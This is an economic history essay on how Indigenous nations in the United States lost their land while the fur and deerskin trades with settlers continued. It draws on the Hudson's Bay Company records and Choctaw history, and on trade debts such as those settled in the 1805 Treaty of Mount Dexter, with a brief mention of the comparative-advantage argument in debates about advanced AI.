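# How Indigenous Nations Lost Their Land While Trade With Settlers Continued

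## Gains from trade, the right to refuse, and the land that was lost

Between the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, Indigenous nations lost nearly all the land in what is now the United States to settlers and their governments. An Indigenous nation here means a self-governing people that held territory before European settlement. For much of the same period, these nations traded furs and deerskins to the newcomers for iron, cloth and guns, and both sides kept choosing to trade. A similar combination of trade and land loss occurred in Hawaii and New Zealand in the nineteenth century.

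In elementary economics, voluntary trade leaves both sides better off only in comparison with refusing to trade. This makes it much less odd that Indigenous nations lost their land while trade with settlers continued.

### What the theory of comparative advantage compares

Adam Smith showed in the eighteenth century how two parties can both benefit from trade. Econlib's *Benefits of Trade and Comparative Advantage* credits David Ricardo with the stronger idea that both can benefit even if one of them is better at producing everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. Without trade, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170 to have one unit of each. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap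 one unit for one, each country still has one unit of each, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

The saving comes from a difference between the countries in how much work wine takes relative to cloth. A unit of wine takes England as much work as 1.2 units of cloth, and takes Portugal as much as 0.89. Both countries gain if the terms of trade, meaning how much of one good a party must give for another, fall anywhere between those two numbers.

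Trading partners gain relative to the hours each would have spent working alone. Working alone is the fallback, which is what a party can secure if it refuses to trade. (Economists call this the "outside option", or "autarky" when it means self-sufficiency.) *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this comparison makes sense only if each party can choose to be left alone. Each must have a right to withdraw, which is the ability to refuse a deal and keep its land, goods and freedom. If England's ruler had conquered Portugal, the ruler would still have had reason to put Portuguese workers where they produced most, but whether Portugal gained would have depended on the ruler's wishes.

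The theorem compares trading with leaving the other party alone, not with seizure. A party strong enough to take its neighbour's land might gain more by taking it than by trading.

This gap is why the history comes up in arguments about advanced AI. Some people expect comparative advantage to ensure that humans can earn a living even if machines are better at every task. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responds with the example of Native Americans, whose labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

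### An invented example: the price of a kettle

In this fictional example, a hunter needs a cooking vessel and can make one in 8 days. A trader offers a metal kettle for 3 pelts. Each pelt takes the hunter 2 days to get, so trading for the kettle takes 6 days of work, 2 fewer than making a vessel.

Then settlers take the land where the hunter's village gathered its materials. The trapping grounds lie elsewhere, so a pelt still takes 2 days, but making a vessel now requires long journeys and takes 20. The trader knows this, has no competitor nearby, and raises the price to 9 pelts, or 18 days of work. The hunter still buys, because trading saves 2 days over making the vessel. But the hunter is 12 days worse off than before the land was taken, when buying a vessel took only 6 days of work.

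| | Days to make a vessel | Price of a kettle | Days to earn the kettle | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the land loss | 8 | 3 pelts | 6 | 2 days |
| After it, at the old price | 20 | 3 pelts | 6 | 14 days |
| After it, at the new price | 20 | 9 pelts | 18 | 2 days |

The middle row shows that if the trader had left the price alone, the gain from trade would have risen from 2 days to 14, even though the hunter would have paid the same price as before. A large gain from trade can therefore be a sign of a ruined fallback, and it is a poor guide to how anyone is doing over time. The theorem holds in all three rows, but it does not guarantee that the hunter keeps the fallback.

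A worse fallback raises the most a hunter would pay, but whether the price itself rises depends on competition. A sensible hunter would have paid at most 4 pelts before the land loss and up to 10 afterwards. A second trader willing to sell at 4 pelts would undo most of the damage. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the Indigenous party is selling to a single buyer, which is how British and then American law arranged land sales.

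The example also assumes that the hunter can always refuse the trade and spend the 20 days instead. If the trader could call on soldiers, refusing might be far worse for the hunter than spending 20 days, and the sum in the last column would no longer mean much.

eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* lists kettles among the goods that Indigenous suppliers of the Hudson's Bay Company, the British fur-trading firm, bought with furs, along with guns, nets, needles and knives. It also cites the economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, who hold that these goods raised the suppliers' material standard of living above its level before contact. If they are right, the first row of the table is a reasonably accurate description of the early trade.

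Indigenous nations also traded land. Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers Between American Indians* argues that while Europeans were few and the tracts small, it was reasonable to give up a little land for goods that nobody else could supply. But land, unlike pelts, was what a nation relied on if it refused to trade. Each sale could slightly weaken its bargaining position in the next, and so could sales by its neighbours, over which it had no say.

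### Owning land and governing it

"Losing land" can mean losing property in it, sovereignty over it, or both. Property in land is a bundle of rights to use the land, keep others off it, and transfer it. Sovereignty is the power to make and enforce law over a territory. Either can change hands without the other. If a Dutch investor buys a ranch in Montana, the investor owns the ranch, but the purchase does not put it under Dutch law.

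In colonial North America, when a settler bought a field from an Indigenous nation, the parties could disagree in good faith about whether the settler now owned land under that nation's law or the field had come under the colony's jurisdiction. Even if the prices were fair, after enough of these sales the nation would struggle to enforce its own rules on its remaining land. A sale from one government to another avoids this problem because it moves the border and settles whose law applies on each side. A transfer of land from an Indigenous nation to a government by treaty, agreement or statute is called a cession.

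Sovereignty affects a nation's fallback because whoever governs also writes the rules for the next sale. The historian Eric Foner (2006), reviewing Stuart Banner's book *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, observes that the colonies, and later the states and the federal government, controlled the legal system that defined property. He ranks this control with military might as a form of power. American courts used that power, and by 1823 the Supreme Court had reduced the nations' ownership to a right of occupancy, which lawyers call Indian title. A nation that keeps its fields but cannot decide who enters them, or which court hears the complaint, has lost part of its right to withdraw.

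Banner (2005), the standard legal history of these transfers, argues that land deals ranged from free exchange to outright theft, depending on the balance of power at the time and place. Early on, Indigenous nations sold land to strengthen alliances and get manufactured goods, and epidemics had left many of them with more land than they could use. Deals became more coercive over time. American independence sped up this change by replacing officials in London, who wanted to avoid frontier wars, with governments answerable to voters who wanted land.

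Foner accepts much of this but thinks Banner plays down conquest. Banner writes that purchase accounted for much more land than conquest did, but gives no figures. Foner's counterexample is the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, where an American army under Anthony Wayne defeated the forces of the nations resisting settlement in the Ohio country. In the treaty that followed, the nations gave up most of what is now Ohio for a fee. Whether that was a purchase depends not on the fee but on what would have happened if they had refused to sign, and after such a defeat, refusing was unlikely to mean keeping the land. A tally of acres "bought" and "conquered" would require that judgement for each treaty, which may be why nobody in this exchange offers one.

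### The order of events

The fur trade began before settlers arrived in large numbers. Carlos and Lewis trace it to European fishermen who crossed the Atlantic for cod and also traded knives, ironware and textiles for the pelts of small animals. Firms that dealt only in furs appeared in the late sixteenth century, when beaver hats became fashionable. Settlers arrived in growing numbers during the seventeenth century. Sometimes they bought land, in some cases from people who had no authority to sell it, and sometimes they cleared the forest and stayed without buying it. In 1763 the British Crown barred settlers from the land west of the Appalachians and reserved for itself the right to buy Indigenous land.

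The new United States at first claimed the land of Britain's Indigenous allies by right of conquest. Congress soon learned what enforcing that claim would take, and went back to buying land. Under a 1790 act, a sale by an Indigenous nation was valid only if made at a public treaty held under federal authority. In 1804 a traveller to Detroit found residents still relying on private purchases, according to Central Michigan University. But treaties remained the main legal instrument for acquiring land until 1871, when Congress ended treaty-making and turned to statutes and presidential orders.

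In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act and set aside $500,000 to move eastern nations across the Mississippi. Soldiers forced thousands of Cherokee west in 1838 and 1839, on what became known as the Trail of Tears. By 1855 federal officials counted 315,000 Indigenous people in the country, of whom only 8,500 lived east of the river.

Supporters of removal had expected distance to keep settlers away for a very long time, perhaps centuries, but that hope failed in less than twenty years. Migrants bound for the Pacific were crossing the nations' territory in the 1840s, and the California gold rush greatly increased their number. From the 1850s, virtually every new treaty combined a cession with a reservation, a smaller and usually remote tract set apart for the nation's own use. By 1881, the federal government judged that little or no Indigenous land remained outside such arrangements.

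Allotment, the division of a reservation's common land into individually held parcels, became general policy with the Dawes Act of 1887 and lasted until 1934. Many parcels ended up in fee simple, meaning full private ownership with the right to sell, and much of that land passed out of Indigenous ownership.

### How much land

The most thorough estimate of total land loss covers the 48 contiguous states. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) used treaties, court records, government archives and the nations' own publications to map where each nation had once lived, and compared the result with the land that federal or state authorities recognize today. The area with at least one nation present fell by 93.9 percent, from about 7.01 million square kilometres to about 427,000.

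They also calculated a second figure, 98.9 percent, by counting each piece of ground once for every nation that had lived on it. This figure is closer to the sum of the nations' individual losses, while 93.9 percent is the better measure of the share of the country's land that was lost. The averages don't show how complete the loss was for many nations, since 42.1 percent of those in the data have no recognized land at all. Among the nations that still have some, the median holding is 0.4 percent of the historical area.

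Farrell and colleagues measured past land less precisely than present land. If a nation had territory in a county, they counted the whole county as that nation's, whereas they measured today's holdings from much finer census maps. This probably exaggerates the loss. The 98.9 percent figure is probably exaggerated more than the other, because it can count the same county in full for several nations. Gaps in the historical record make the loss look smaller.

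The estimate of land loss also depends on a generous definition of present-day land. The 427,000 square kilometres, or about 105 million acres, include Oklahoma's tribal statistical areas, which the Census Bureau uses for its counts and which do not record land ownership. Trust land covers roughly half as much, 55 million acres according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2021) and 56.2 million according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The federal government holds legal title to this land for an Indigenous owner, who cannot freely sell it. Counting trust land alone would put the loss nearer 97 percent, but would leave out land that nations and their members own in other ways. Part of the discrepancy comes from the difference between sovereignty and property, because a reservation boundary marks jurisdiction, and people who are not Indigenous may own fee-simple land inside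 it.

The historian Claudio Saunt has mapped the land transfers by date, and Slate's *Interactive Time-Lapse Map* (2014) shows that they totaled over 1.5 billion acres between 1776 and 1887. Farrell and colleagues mapped a historical area of about 1.73 billion acres, so even allowing for different methods, most of the loss fell within those 111 years, after two centuries of fur trade. Allotment came later and took far less, about 90 million acres by the usual figure, but the nations and their members held only some 138 million acres when it began.

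## What the fur and deerskin trades gave Indigenous nations, and whether they created dependence

By the time the largest land losses began, in the late eighteenth century, many Indigenous nations had been selling furs and deerskins to Europeans for generations. Historians disagree about how the trade affected them. In *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), Richard White argues that trade and liquor left the Choctaws, in what is now Mississippi, destitute and reliant on European goods before the United States removed them in the 1830s. In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), Carlos and Lewis draw on more than seventy years of Hudson's Bay Company records to study the trade on Hudson Bay, in what is now Canada. They found that Indigenous customers were demanding and lived about as well as poor English families.

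Whether the trade created dependence is easier to test if a nation counts as dependent only when it could no longer have fed, clothed and defended itself once the trade stopped. A looser definition could cover anyone who buys a kettle. Miller (1984), reviewing *The Roots of Dependency*, describes dependence slightly differently, as relying on a system for basic subsistence while having virtually no control over it. Control matters because a nation with two rival suppliers may need their goods badly and still get them cheaply.

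### How hunters sold furs on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company received its charter in 1670 and built posts along the shore of the bay. The largest, York Factory, drew furs from nearly a million square kilometres. *Agents of their Own Desires* (2001), a paper by Carlos and Lewis on what the company's customers bought, puts the population of that area at roughly 8,600, mainly Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa. Indigenous hunters killed the animals and prepared the skins, as the company's employees did not trap. Households or communities decided who would take the furs to the bay, a journey of a few hundred miles. Some who made the trip were middlemen carrying other people's furs.

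Trading began with a ceremony at which the post's manager gave presents, and then the two sides bartered. The company kept its accounts in "made beaver", a unit equal to the price of one prime beaver skin. At the official prices, a marten skin counted for a third of a made beaver, a gallon of brandy cost 4 made beaver, and a blanket cost 7, or 21 marten skins.

Managers usually charged more than the official prices for European goods, and the company called the difference the overplus. Carlos and Lewis use the accounts for 1730 to work out what hunters actually received. That year they brought in furs with an official value of 47,656 made beaver. They took home goods with an official value of 31,834, plus presents worth 1,900:

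(31,834 + 1,900) ÷ 47,656 = 0.708

Carlos and Lewis express this as a price index of 70.8, where 100 would mean that hunters received goods worth exactly as much, at official prices, as their furs. The company had to cover its ships, wages and tariffs, so the gap does not measure cheating. The index is more useful for tracking changes in the hunters' terms of trade.

The index of fur prices stayed near 70 until the 1730s, when French traders began moving into the country behind the English posts. Hunters could now sell to the French closer to home or carry their furs on to Hudson Bay, and they used this competition to get better terms. At York Factory the index jumped in 1738, the year the French trader la Vérendrye set up a post in the area. By the early 1750s it had reached 115, so the same furs bought over 60 percent more than they had twenty years earlier.

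French competition was one reason the company paid hunters more, and rising prices in London were another. Carlos and Lewis report that the London price of a beaver skin rose from a little over 5 shillings in the 1710s to more than 12 in the years from 1746 to 1763, so the company could afford to pay hunters more. But without rivals, it would have had less reason to share the increase. Binnema (2012), reviewing *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, accepts that the prices hunters could get depended markedly on how much French competition the company faced at that time and place.

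The index does not capture one limit on the hunters' bargaining power. The company paid them in credit until the late nineteenth century, as eCampusOntario points out, so although they could choose between buyers, they had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs.

### What the furs bought

In 1740, guns, ammunition, knives and other tools made up 44 percent of the value of the goods hunters received at York Factory. Tobacco and alcohol made up 24 percent, and other luxuries, mostly cloth, made up 23 percent. The remaining 9 percent was household goods, mainly kettles and blankets.

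Customers were hard to please. In 1739 James Isham, who ran the post, sent London a list of the faults Indigenous buyers had found in nineteen kinds of goods. The blankets were six to nine inches too short, and the rings were too wide for most women's fingers. Flaws in metal were more serious, because water froze in small cracks and caused hatchets to break and guns to burst. Buyers who had learned this turned down cracked hatchets even after travelling hundreds of miles. The company also tried and failed to sell them sheepskins and brass collars.

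Carlos and Lewis conclude from such refusals that Indigenous groups did not depend on European technology. This goes further than the evidence, because a buyer who can refuse a bad hatchet and wait for a better one may still need hatchets. Thomas Macklish, the chief manager at York Factory in 1730 and one of their sources, wrote that hunters would not take cracked hatchets "unless they are necessitated", which suggests that sometimes they were.

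The evidence on alcohol is stronger. York Factory supplied fewer than 500 gallons in 1740, which Carlos and Lewis calculate was hardly enough for five two-ounce drinks per person per year. In England at about the same time, people drank 1.4 gallons of gin per person per year, more than twenty times as much. But perhaps only 5 percent of the population came to trade. If those people drank all the alcohol, each had about 100 drinks a year, probably most of them in the summer. Alcohol's share of spending also grew as fur prices rose. It was below 10 percent until the late 1740s, but from 1750 it equalled or exceeded tobacco's share, which was usually 15 to 20 percent.

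### Higher prices and fewer beaver

Carlos and Lewis found that Indigenous hunters brought in more furs as prices rose. Many writers on the fur trade believed the opposite, that hunters wanted a fixed quantity of goods and would trap less when prices rose because fewer skins would buy them. The hunters spent much of the extra income on luxuries, and the share of spending that went on guns, ammunition and tools fell from over 60 percent before 1720 to about 30 percent from the 1740s onwards.

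The extra trapping reduced the number of beaver. Nobody counted the animals at the time, so Carlos and Lewis estimate the stock with a standard model of population growth:

ΔX = aX − bX² − H

Here X is the number of beaver, ΔX is the change over a year, and H is the number that hunters kill. The constant a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and b slows that growth as the land fills up. Without hunting, the population adds the most animals per year when it is at half its maximum size. Hunters can therefore take the most beaver every year without shrinking the population if it stays at that size.

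In their simulations, the population stayed around this level until the 1730s and then fell by about half. The equation implies that the smaller population could support a steady harvest only three-quarters as large. The number of skins reaching the company fell even further. York Factory received an average of 34,300 a year from 1740 to 1743 and 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Fort Albany, another post on the bay, received almost 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749 but only 3,600 in 1770.

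In a review of *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Stephen (2012) objects that these estimates assume a predictable relationship between the skins the company bought and the animals hunters killed, although French traders were taking a share that was recorded less carefully. Binnema notes that the book wrongly treats people as the beaver's only important predators, but thinks its conclusion about overhunting fits with other research. The collapse at Fort Albany is so large that these problems probably cast more doubt on its timing and size than on whether it happened.

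Higher prices gave hunters a reason to conserve beaver, but Carlos and Lewis think that rules about sharing food discouraged this. A group could keep outsiders from taking furs for trade on its territory, but outsiders could still kill beaver there to eat. This was sensible insurance where a hunting party might starve. It also meant that someone else might eat the beaver a family had spared. Together, higher prices and this rule led hunters to deplete the beaver they traded for goods.

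Carlos and Lewis also compare the hunters' living standards with those of English workers. According to Binnema, they judge that the hunters had a far better diet, somewhat better clothing, worse housing and fewer luxuries. They conclude that the real incomes of Indigenous people and low-income English families were "not very different". The publisher's description places the hunters above most European workers and calls the eighteenth century a "golden age". Stephen doubts that anyone can make such a comparison. Carlos and Lewis themselves concede that the result depends on how much weight one gives to each part of the comparison.

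Even if the comparison is right, most of the hunters' advantage may have had little to do with the trade. They were better off mainly in their food, which they did not buy from Europeans. Guns and kettles may have helped them get and cook it, but their rich diet of game and fish is at least partly evidence that they could have lived well without the trade.

### The Choctaws and the rival empires

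The Choctaws were farmers as well as hunters. Carson (1995) estimates in *Horses and the Economy and Culture of the Choctaw Indians* that crops provided two-thirds of their diet and game the other third. When the French colonized Louisiana in 1699, the Choctaws could easily get deerskins and were glad to exchange them for guns, cloth and metal goods. They also had an army, which France wanted more than leather.

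*The Poor Red Man and the Great Father* (Van Hoak, 2003) describes how the Choctaws used the rivalry between France and England to bargain with both, a practice historians call the play-off system. The French needed Choctaw allies against the English, so they gave them guns and other presents as well as selling them goods. English traders arrived in 1729, and that year a chief named Patlaco complained to a French official that a French trader gave only twenty bullets for a deerskin, while the English gave twice as many. The play-off system could also divide the nation. In the late 1740s, Choctaws who favoured France fought a civil war against those who favoured England, which is the subject of Sparacio's *In Time of Iron-Age* (2018).

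The system required at least two competing powers. When France withdrew in 1763, a British officer told the Choctaws that they would now receive presents only if they deserved them, and that they must stop running from one nation to another. Some Choctaws responded by robbing English traders. The Choctaws' bargaining position recovered during the American Revolution, when both Britain and Spain wanted their support. In 1779 a leader called Red Topknott told the British that "whoever gives us the most will be the most Regarded".

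After Britain's defeat, Spain and the United States competed for influence over the Choctaws until a treaty settled the two countries' border dispute in 1795. Spanish influence in the region then declined rapidly. By the early nineteenth century, the only government left for the Choctaws to bargain with was the United States, which wanted their land.

Meanwhile, the Choctaws were running out of deer. Carson writes that the deerskin trade intensified after 1763, when Britain took over from France. By the 1780s the Choctaws wanted more European goods than they could pay for at British prices, and they overhunted deer to make up the difference. Hunters had to travel farther, eventually crossing the Mississippi River, and by the end of the century the trade had gone into permanent decline.

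White considers the market the critical cause of this collapse and says traders used liquor to draw the Choctaws into the market. According to Van Hoak's summary of White in *Untangling the Roots of Dependency* (1999), by the 1770s the Choctaws could no longer feed and clothe themselves adequately without Europeans. Liquor was certainly a more serious problem here than on Hudson Bay. In a 1772 complaint quoted by Carlos and Lewis, Choctaw chiefs compared the rum reaching them from Mobile and the nearby plantations to "a great Sea". A 2012 blog post on *The Roots of Dependency* puts rum at 80 percent of the trade. That figure is second-hand and may describe a bad period, but even half of it would be several times alcohol's share at York Factory in 1740.

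### Van Hoak's reply

White's evidence for dependence includes speeches that Choctaw chiefs made to the British in 1772. One chief, Appapaye, described his people as poor, ignorant and unable to help themselves. White thought earlier requests for goods had not been so self-abasing, and took the change as a sign that the Choctaws had given in.

Van Hoak shows that Choctaws had spoken this way before 1772. In 1751 they told the English that they were very poor and could not buy ammunition or clothes, and they offered their loyalty in return for presents. In 1765 another chief called himself "a poor ignorant savage" who could not support his family. Choctaws used this language while several empires were competing for their loyalty, so it does not show that they had become destitute by 1772.

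Van Hoak also explains what Choctaw chiefs meant when they called a European official "father". In a Choctaw family, the mother's brother had authority over the children. A father had none, but owed them affection and gifts. A chief who called the French or British king his father was therefore claiming a right to presents without promising obedience. Europeans, who thought fathers gave orders, took a long time to understand this. Some of the speeches also contained threats. Nassuba Mingo told the British in 1765 that he could not keep his warriors in order without presents.

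Choctaw leaders could be just as willing to bend the facts. When the United States offered the Choctaws land in the west around 1820, a chief named Pushmataha called it rough country that had bruised his feet. In 1824, when the Americans wanted to buy part of it back, he praised it, explaining when asked that he was now the seller rather than the buyer.

If the Choctaws pleaded poverty in good years and bad, their speeches are little help in judging whether they were poor or comfortable. Historians have to look at what the Choctaws ate, owned and sold.

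More important here, Van Hoak also argues that White overstated the damage from liquor, ignored Choctaw efforts to control it, and gave the Choctaws too little credit for adapting to the market. Carson's research supports much of this. After the deerskin trade declined, Choctaws sold beeswax, honey, chestnuts and tallow. Women sold corn and fodder to American travellers at prices they set themselves, for cash they could spend with any trader. In 1823 the nation organized a mounted police force, partly to stop the rum trade.

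By 1829 the Choctaws owned about 15,000 horses, or 0.7 per person, compared with 0.8 in the state of Mississippi in 1840. Carson reports that even most children had some, so a few rich families cannot account for the figure. This is hard to reconcile with White's picture of a destitute nation on the eve of removal. But the new economy came after a real collapse, and the Choctaws built it with less land and fewer deer than their grandparents had.

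### Agency and motives

Van Hoak's reply was part of a broader change in how historians write about Indigenous nations. Daggar's *Historians Disagree* describes a wave of influential work that, by the 1990s, treated Indigenous people as actors who shaped the continent's history. Scholars in Native American and Indigenous studies, many of them Indigenous, later argued that this work was still too detached from Indigenous communities. They wanted historians to make more use of oral traditions, objects and the knowledge of living people, and to stop arranging everything around events in United States history.

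Historians now widely accept that Indigenous people had agency, meaning the capacity to act on their own purposes. Pekka Hämäläinen's *Indigenous Continent* (2022) and Ned Blackhawk's *The Rediscovery of America* (2023) both reflect this view by putting Indigenous agency at the centre of American history. Hämäläinen is more concerned than Blackhawk to avoid making the colonial outcome look inevitable. Neither book settles why people acted as they did. Calling a powerful Indigenous nation an "empire", for example, helps readers recognize its power, but may also lead them to assume that its people wanted what European empires wanted.

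Research on trade has the same difficulty. In Carlos and Lewis's book, hunters respond to prices much as European workers did, and Stephen complains that the book takes an unimaginative view of what else might have motivated them. Van Hoak's account of the word "father" is more convincing on this point because it draws on knowledge of how Choctaw families worked. The Choctaws thought the French owed them presents, which could not be learned from a price index.

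A people can also bargain skilfully at every stage and still become dependent if each bargain leaves it with fewer options. Miller reads White as describing something like this, with nations trying to adapt while the environment, their own cultural commitments and the market increasingly limited what they could do. White and his critics therefore disagree less about whether the Choctaws made choices than about how good their remaining choices were.

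### What if the trade had stopped?

In the eighteenth century, Cree hunters on Hudson Bay could almost certainly have fed themselves without European trade. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering, preparing food and other traditional work took up at least 75 to 80 percent of their labour. The Cree also supplied the trading posts with fish and fowl, and if the ships had stopped coming, the Europeans there would have had more trouble finding food than the Cree.

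The Choctaws could probably have fed themselves without trade in an ordinary year, but not safely in a bad one. Losing the traders would not have affected their fields, which produced most of their food. But when crops failed they fell back on game, and they had killed much of it for the trade. Drought ruined their corn in 1792 and 1793, and many observers wrote that they were close to starvation. Ending the trade would not have brought the deer back in time. This part of White's argument does not rely on the speeches, so Van Hoak's criticism of them does not affect it.

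The damage does not seem to have been permanent. Mihesuah (2015) studied the diets of the Five Tribes (the Choctaws and four other nations that the United States had moved from the Southeast to Indian Territory, now Oklahoma). She dates their shift to unhealthy or inadequate food to around the mid-1860s, some thirty years after Choctaw removal. If the Choctaws had lost the ability to feed themselves by the 1770s, they would have had to regain it before the 1860s, on new land.

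Clothing would have been a smaller problem in the north. Hunters there wore beaver skins for a year or more before selling them, and in 1702 the company failed to persuade them to wear cloth instead. The Choctaws had traditionally dressed in deerskin, which became scarcer as they sold more of it. In 1772 Appapaye complained of a Choctaw "miserably wraped up in a Bear Skin", which suggests that bearskins, at least, were still available.

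Kettles would have lasted for some time. People on Hudson Bay cut up worn-out ones for bracelets and refused to sell them back to the company. Choctaw women had made earthen containers before they could buy metal ones. Carlos and Lewis nevertheless think kettles and blankets probably became necessities for those who adopted them. After two or three generations, fewer people might have known how to make the goods these replaced, so losing the trade would have done more harm as time passed.

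Guns and gunpowder come closest to the definition of dependence. Hunters could not make powder from local materials, and the company had to send gunsmiths to its posts to keep the guns working. A Choctaw leader told the British in 1778 that "powder and ball do not grow upon trees". Beaver hunters could manage without guns, since shot ruined good pelts, and they bought less powder and shot over the century. For defence, a nation's need for guns depended on what its enemies had. If all trade had stopped at once, everyone would have gone back to bows, but a nation that lost its supply while its neighbours kept theirs would have been in serious danger.

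This helps explain why the Choctaws lost so much when the rival empires left. They needed gunpowder in both 1750 and 1800, but in 1750 they could get it from either of two governments.

### Trade without settlers

Hudson Bay and the Choctaw country are difficult to compare because settlers came in large numbers only to the Choctaw country. The Hudson's Bay Company wanted furs, and its business there involved neither land nor war. It even set up separate posts for nations that were enemies of each other, since fighting interrupted the supply. Carlos and Lewis's records show what trade could do for Indigenous people under those conditions up to 1770, but not what the same trade would have done with farmers moving in.

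In White's case, by contrast, the deer declined while settlers were arriving, so it is hard to say how much of the Choctaws' trouble came from selling skins. Usner (1992) found that settlers, enslaved Africans and Indigenous people in the lower Mississippi valley had long traded food and other goods with each other on a small scale. Usner attributes the end of this exchange to the growth of immigration and commercial plantations after 1763. The settler population of Mississippi rose from just over 30,000 in 1810 to 75,000 in 1820, according to Carson, and many newcomers squatted on Choctaw land.

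In the northern trade, the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main rival in 1821 and became the only buyer in its market, a monopsony, until the late 1840s. Hunters lost the competition that had once raised their prices. Yet the treaties that transformed the old fur-trade order in the northwest came only in the decades after Canadian confederation in 1867. Losing rival buyers was evidently not enough to make a nation lose its land within a few years. The comparison is rough because much of this region was too cold to attract farmers.

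The Choctaws had no such protection. As late as 1801, the American secretary of war called them the most powerful Indigenous nation in the United States. But that year American officials began to turn presents into annuities, yearly payments promised in return for land. Within two years, a trading firm to which the Choctaws owed money was also asking for land.

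## How trade debts were turned into land cessions

Panton, Leslie & Company, a firm of Scottish merchants, bought deerskins at Pensacola, in Spanish Florida. By 1795 it had a near-monopoly on trade with the Indigenous nations of the Southeast, and by 1800 those nations owed it more than $200,000, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Panton, Leslie & Company*. In 1805 the United States gave the Choctaws money to pay their part of this debt and took about four million acres in return.

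### From a winter's credit to a treaty

Hunters needed powder, shot and blankets before the winter hunt but had no skins to sell until after it, so traders advanced the goods and took payment in the spring. In a hypothetical example, a hunter takes $50 of goods and expects to bring back 100 skins worth 50 cents each. If deer are scarcer and he gets only 90 skins, and the price has dropped to 40 cents, the skins sell for $36 and he still owes $14. He also needs powder for the next winter. Two hundred hunters with the same bad year would together owe $2,800, and fifteen such years would bring the total to $42,000, even without interest.

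The Choctaws were running out of deer for the skin trade by the end of the eighteenth century, and European demand for deer leather fell soon afterwards, as Nichols (2016) explains in *Indian Factories and the American Empire of Commerce*. A trader who then refused further credit would probably get neither the next winter's skins nor repayment of the old debt. Traders had another reason to keep lending once the government had paid a few of them out of treaty money, because the rest could then hope to recover debts that hunting would never clear.

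Individuals owed the debts, but only land was valuable enough to pay them, and the nation held its land in common. A hunter could not mortgage it, and since 1790 a trader could not legally buy it. A treaty got around both restrictions. When the Creeks ceded land in 1802, the United States used $10,000 of a $25,000 payment to settle what "Indians and white persons of the Creek country" owed to a government store. *Treaty with the Creeks, 1802*, published by Oklahoma State University, then gave the Creek nation the right to collect those debts from the debtors. In exchange for common land, the nation had received claims on individuals, some of them white, who had not yet paid.

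### Jefferson's letter and the government trading houses

The store in the Creek case belonged to a network of government trading houses, also called factories. *Congress and the Rise and Fall of Indian Trading Houses, 1795-1822* (Jenkins, 2023) describes how President George Washington persuaded Congress to pay for them. Washington distrusted private traders and wanted to draw the nations away from Britain and Spain. The houses bought furs at market prices and sold goods at cost. Twenty-eight of them operated at various times before Congress closed the system in 1822.

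Thomas Jefferson's party disliked government business ventures, but as president he added four government trading houses in 1802 and four more in 1805. He explained part of his reasoning in a letter of February 27, 1803, to Governor William H. Harrison of the Indiana Territory. He wrote that the government would push its trading houses and would be pleased if "good and influential individuals" in the Indigenous nations ran into debt there. He said that when their debts grew larger than they could pay, they became willing to "lop them off by a cession of lands". Jefferson told Harrison to keep the letter secret, especially from the nations it concerned. He also thought those nations must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them".

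Jefferson plainly hoped for these debts, but it is less clear that the trading houses created many. A dissertation chapter, Access Genealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense*, argues that historians have mistaken a remark for a policy. Henry Dearborn, Jefferson's secretary of war, told the manager of the Chickasaw trading house to give no credit except "in extraordinary cases and to men of note and distinction". The Choctaw house allowed very few debts, and hundreds of letters between the southeastern houses and their superiors contain no plan to lure anyone into debt.

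This evidence is good but not conclusive. Dearborn's exception covered the people Jefferson wanted in debt, and the Creek treaty shows that one trading house was owed $10,000 before Jefferson wrote to Harrison. Still, the trading houses were too small to account for most of what the nations owed. In 1806, their busiest year between 1805 and 1819, the government shipped the houses goods worth $100,659, according to Treasury figures that Jenkins reproduces. Panton, Leslie's unpaid accounts alone had come to twice that.

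The government trading houses may have done more to bring on land cessions by competing with private lenders than by lending. Jefferson expected that selling goods at cost would drive private traders out of business. John Forbes, who ran Panton, Leslie after William Panton died in 1801, concluded that he could not compete with the government for Choctaw deerskins and began trying to collect what the Choctaws already owed.

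### The Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805

While deerskins were profitable, Panton, Leslie wanted the nations to keep their hunting grounds, and its founders urged them to resist American purchases. By the early nineteenth century, the firm wanted the nations to sell. The Encyclopedia of Alabama attributes this change to newer partners who were less hostile to the United States, but the decline of the trade also gave them a good reason, because hunting grounds with few deer were worth more to a creditor if they were sold.

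Forbes first proposed that the Choctaws cede land directly to his firm, which said they owed it $46,000. According to the American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the American government refused but was willing to take the land for itself and pay the traders. Access Genealogy attributes most of the debt to one household, that of Ben James, a white trader who lived among the Choctaws, though Choctaw hunters may well have owed James for some of the same goods.

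Choctaw chiefs nevertheless asked Jefferson to buy land so that they could pay their trade debts. In his *Address to the Brothers of Choctaw Nation* of December 1803, Jefferson agreed, though he wanted land along the Mississippi River, where settlers could form a militia against a European attack. The chiefs eventually gave up a different area, stretching east from the Natchez district to the Tombigbee River.

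In Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805*, the United States promised $50,500 at once and $3,000 a year in goods. Of the first sum, $48,000 was for traders' debts and for livestock and other property that Choctaws had taken or damaged. The other $2,500 went to John Pitchlynn, the American government's interpreter at the negotiations. Three leading chiefs also received $500 each, and $150 a year while they held office.

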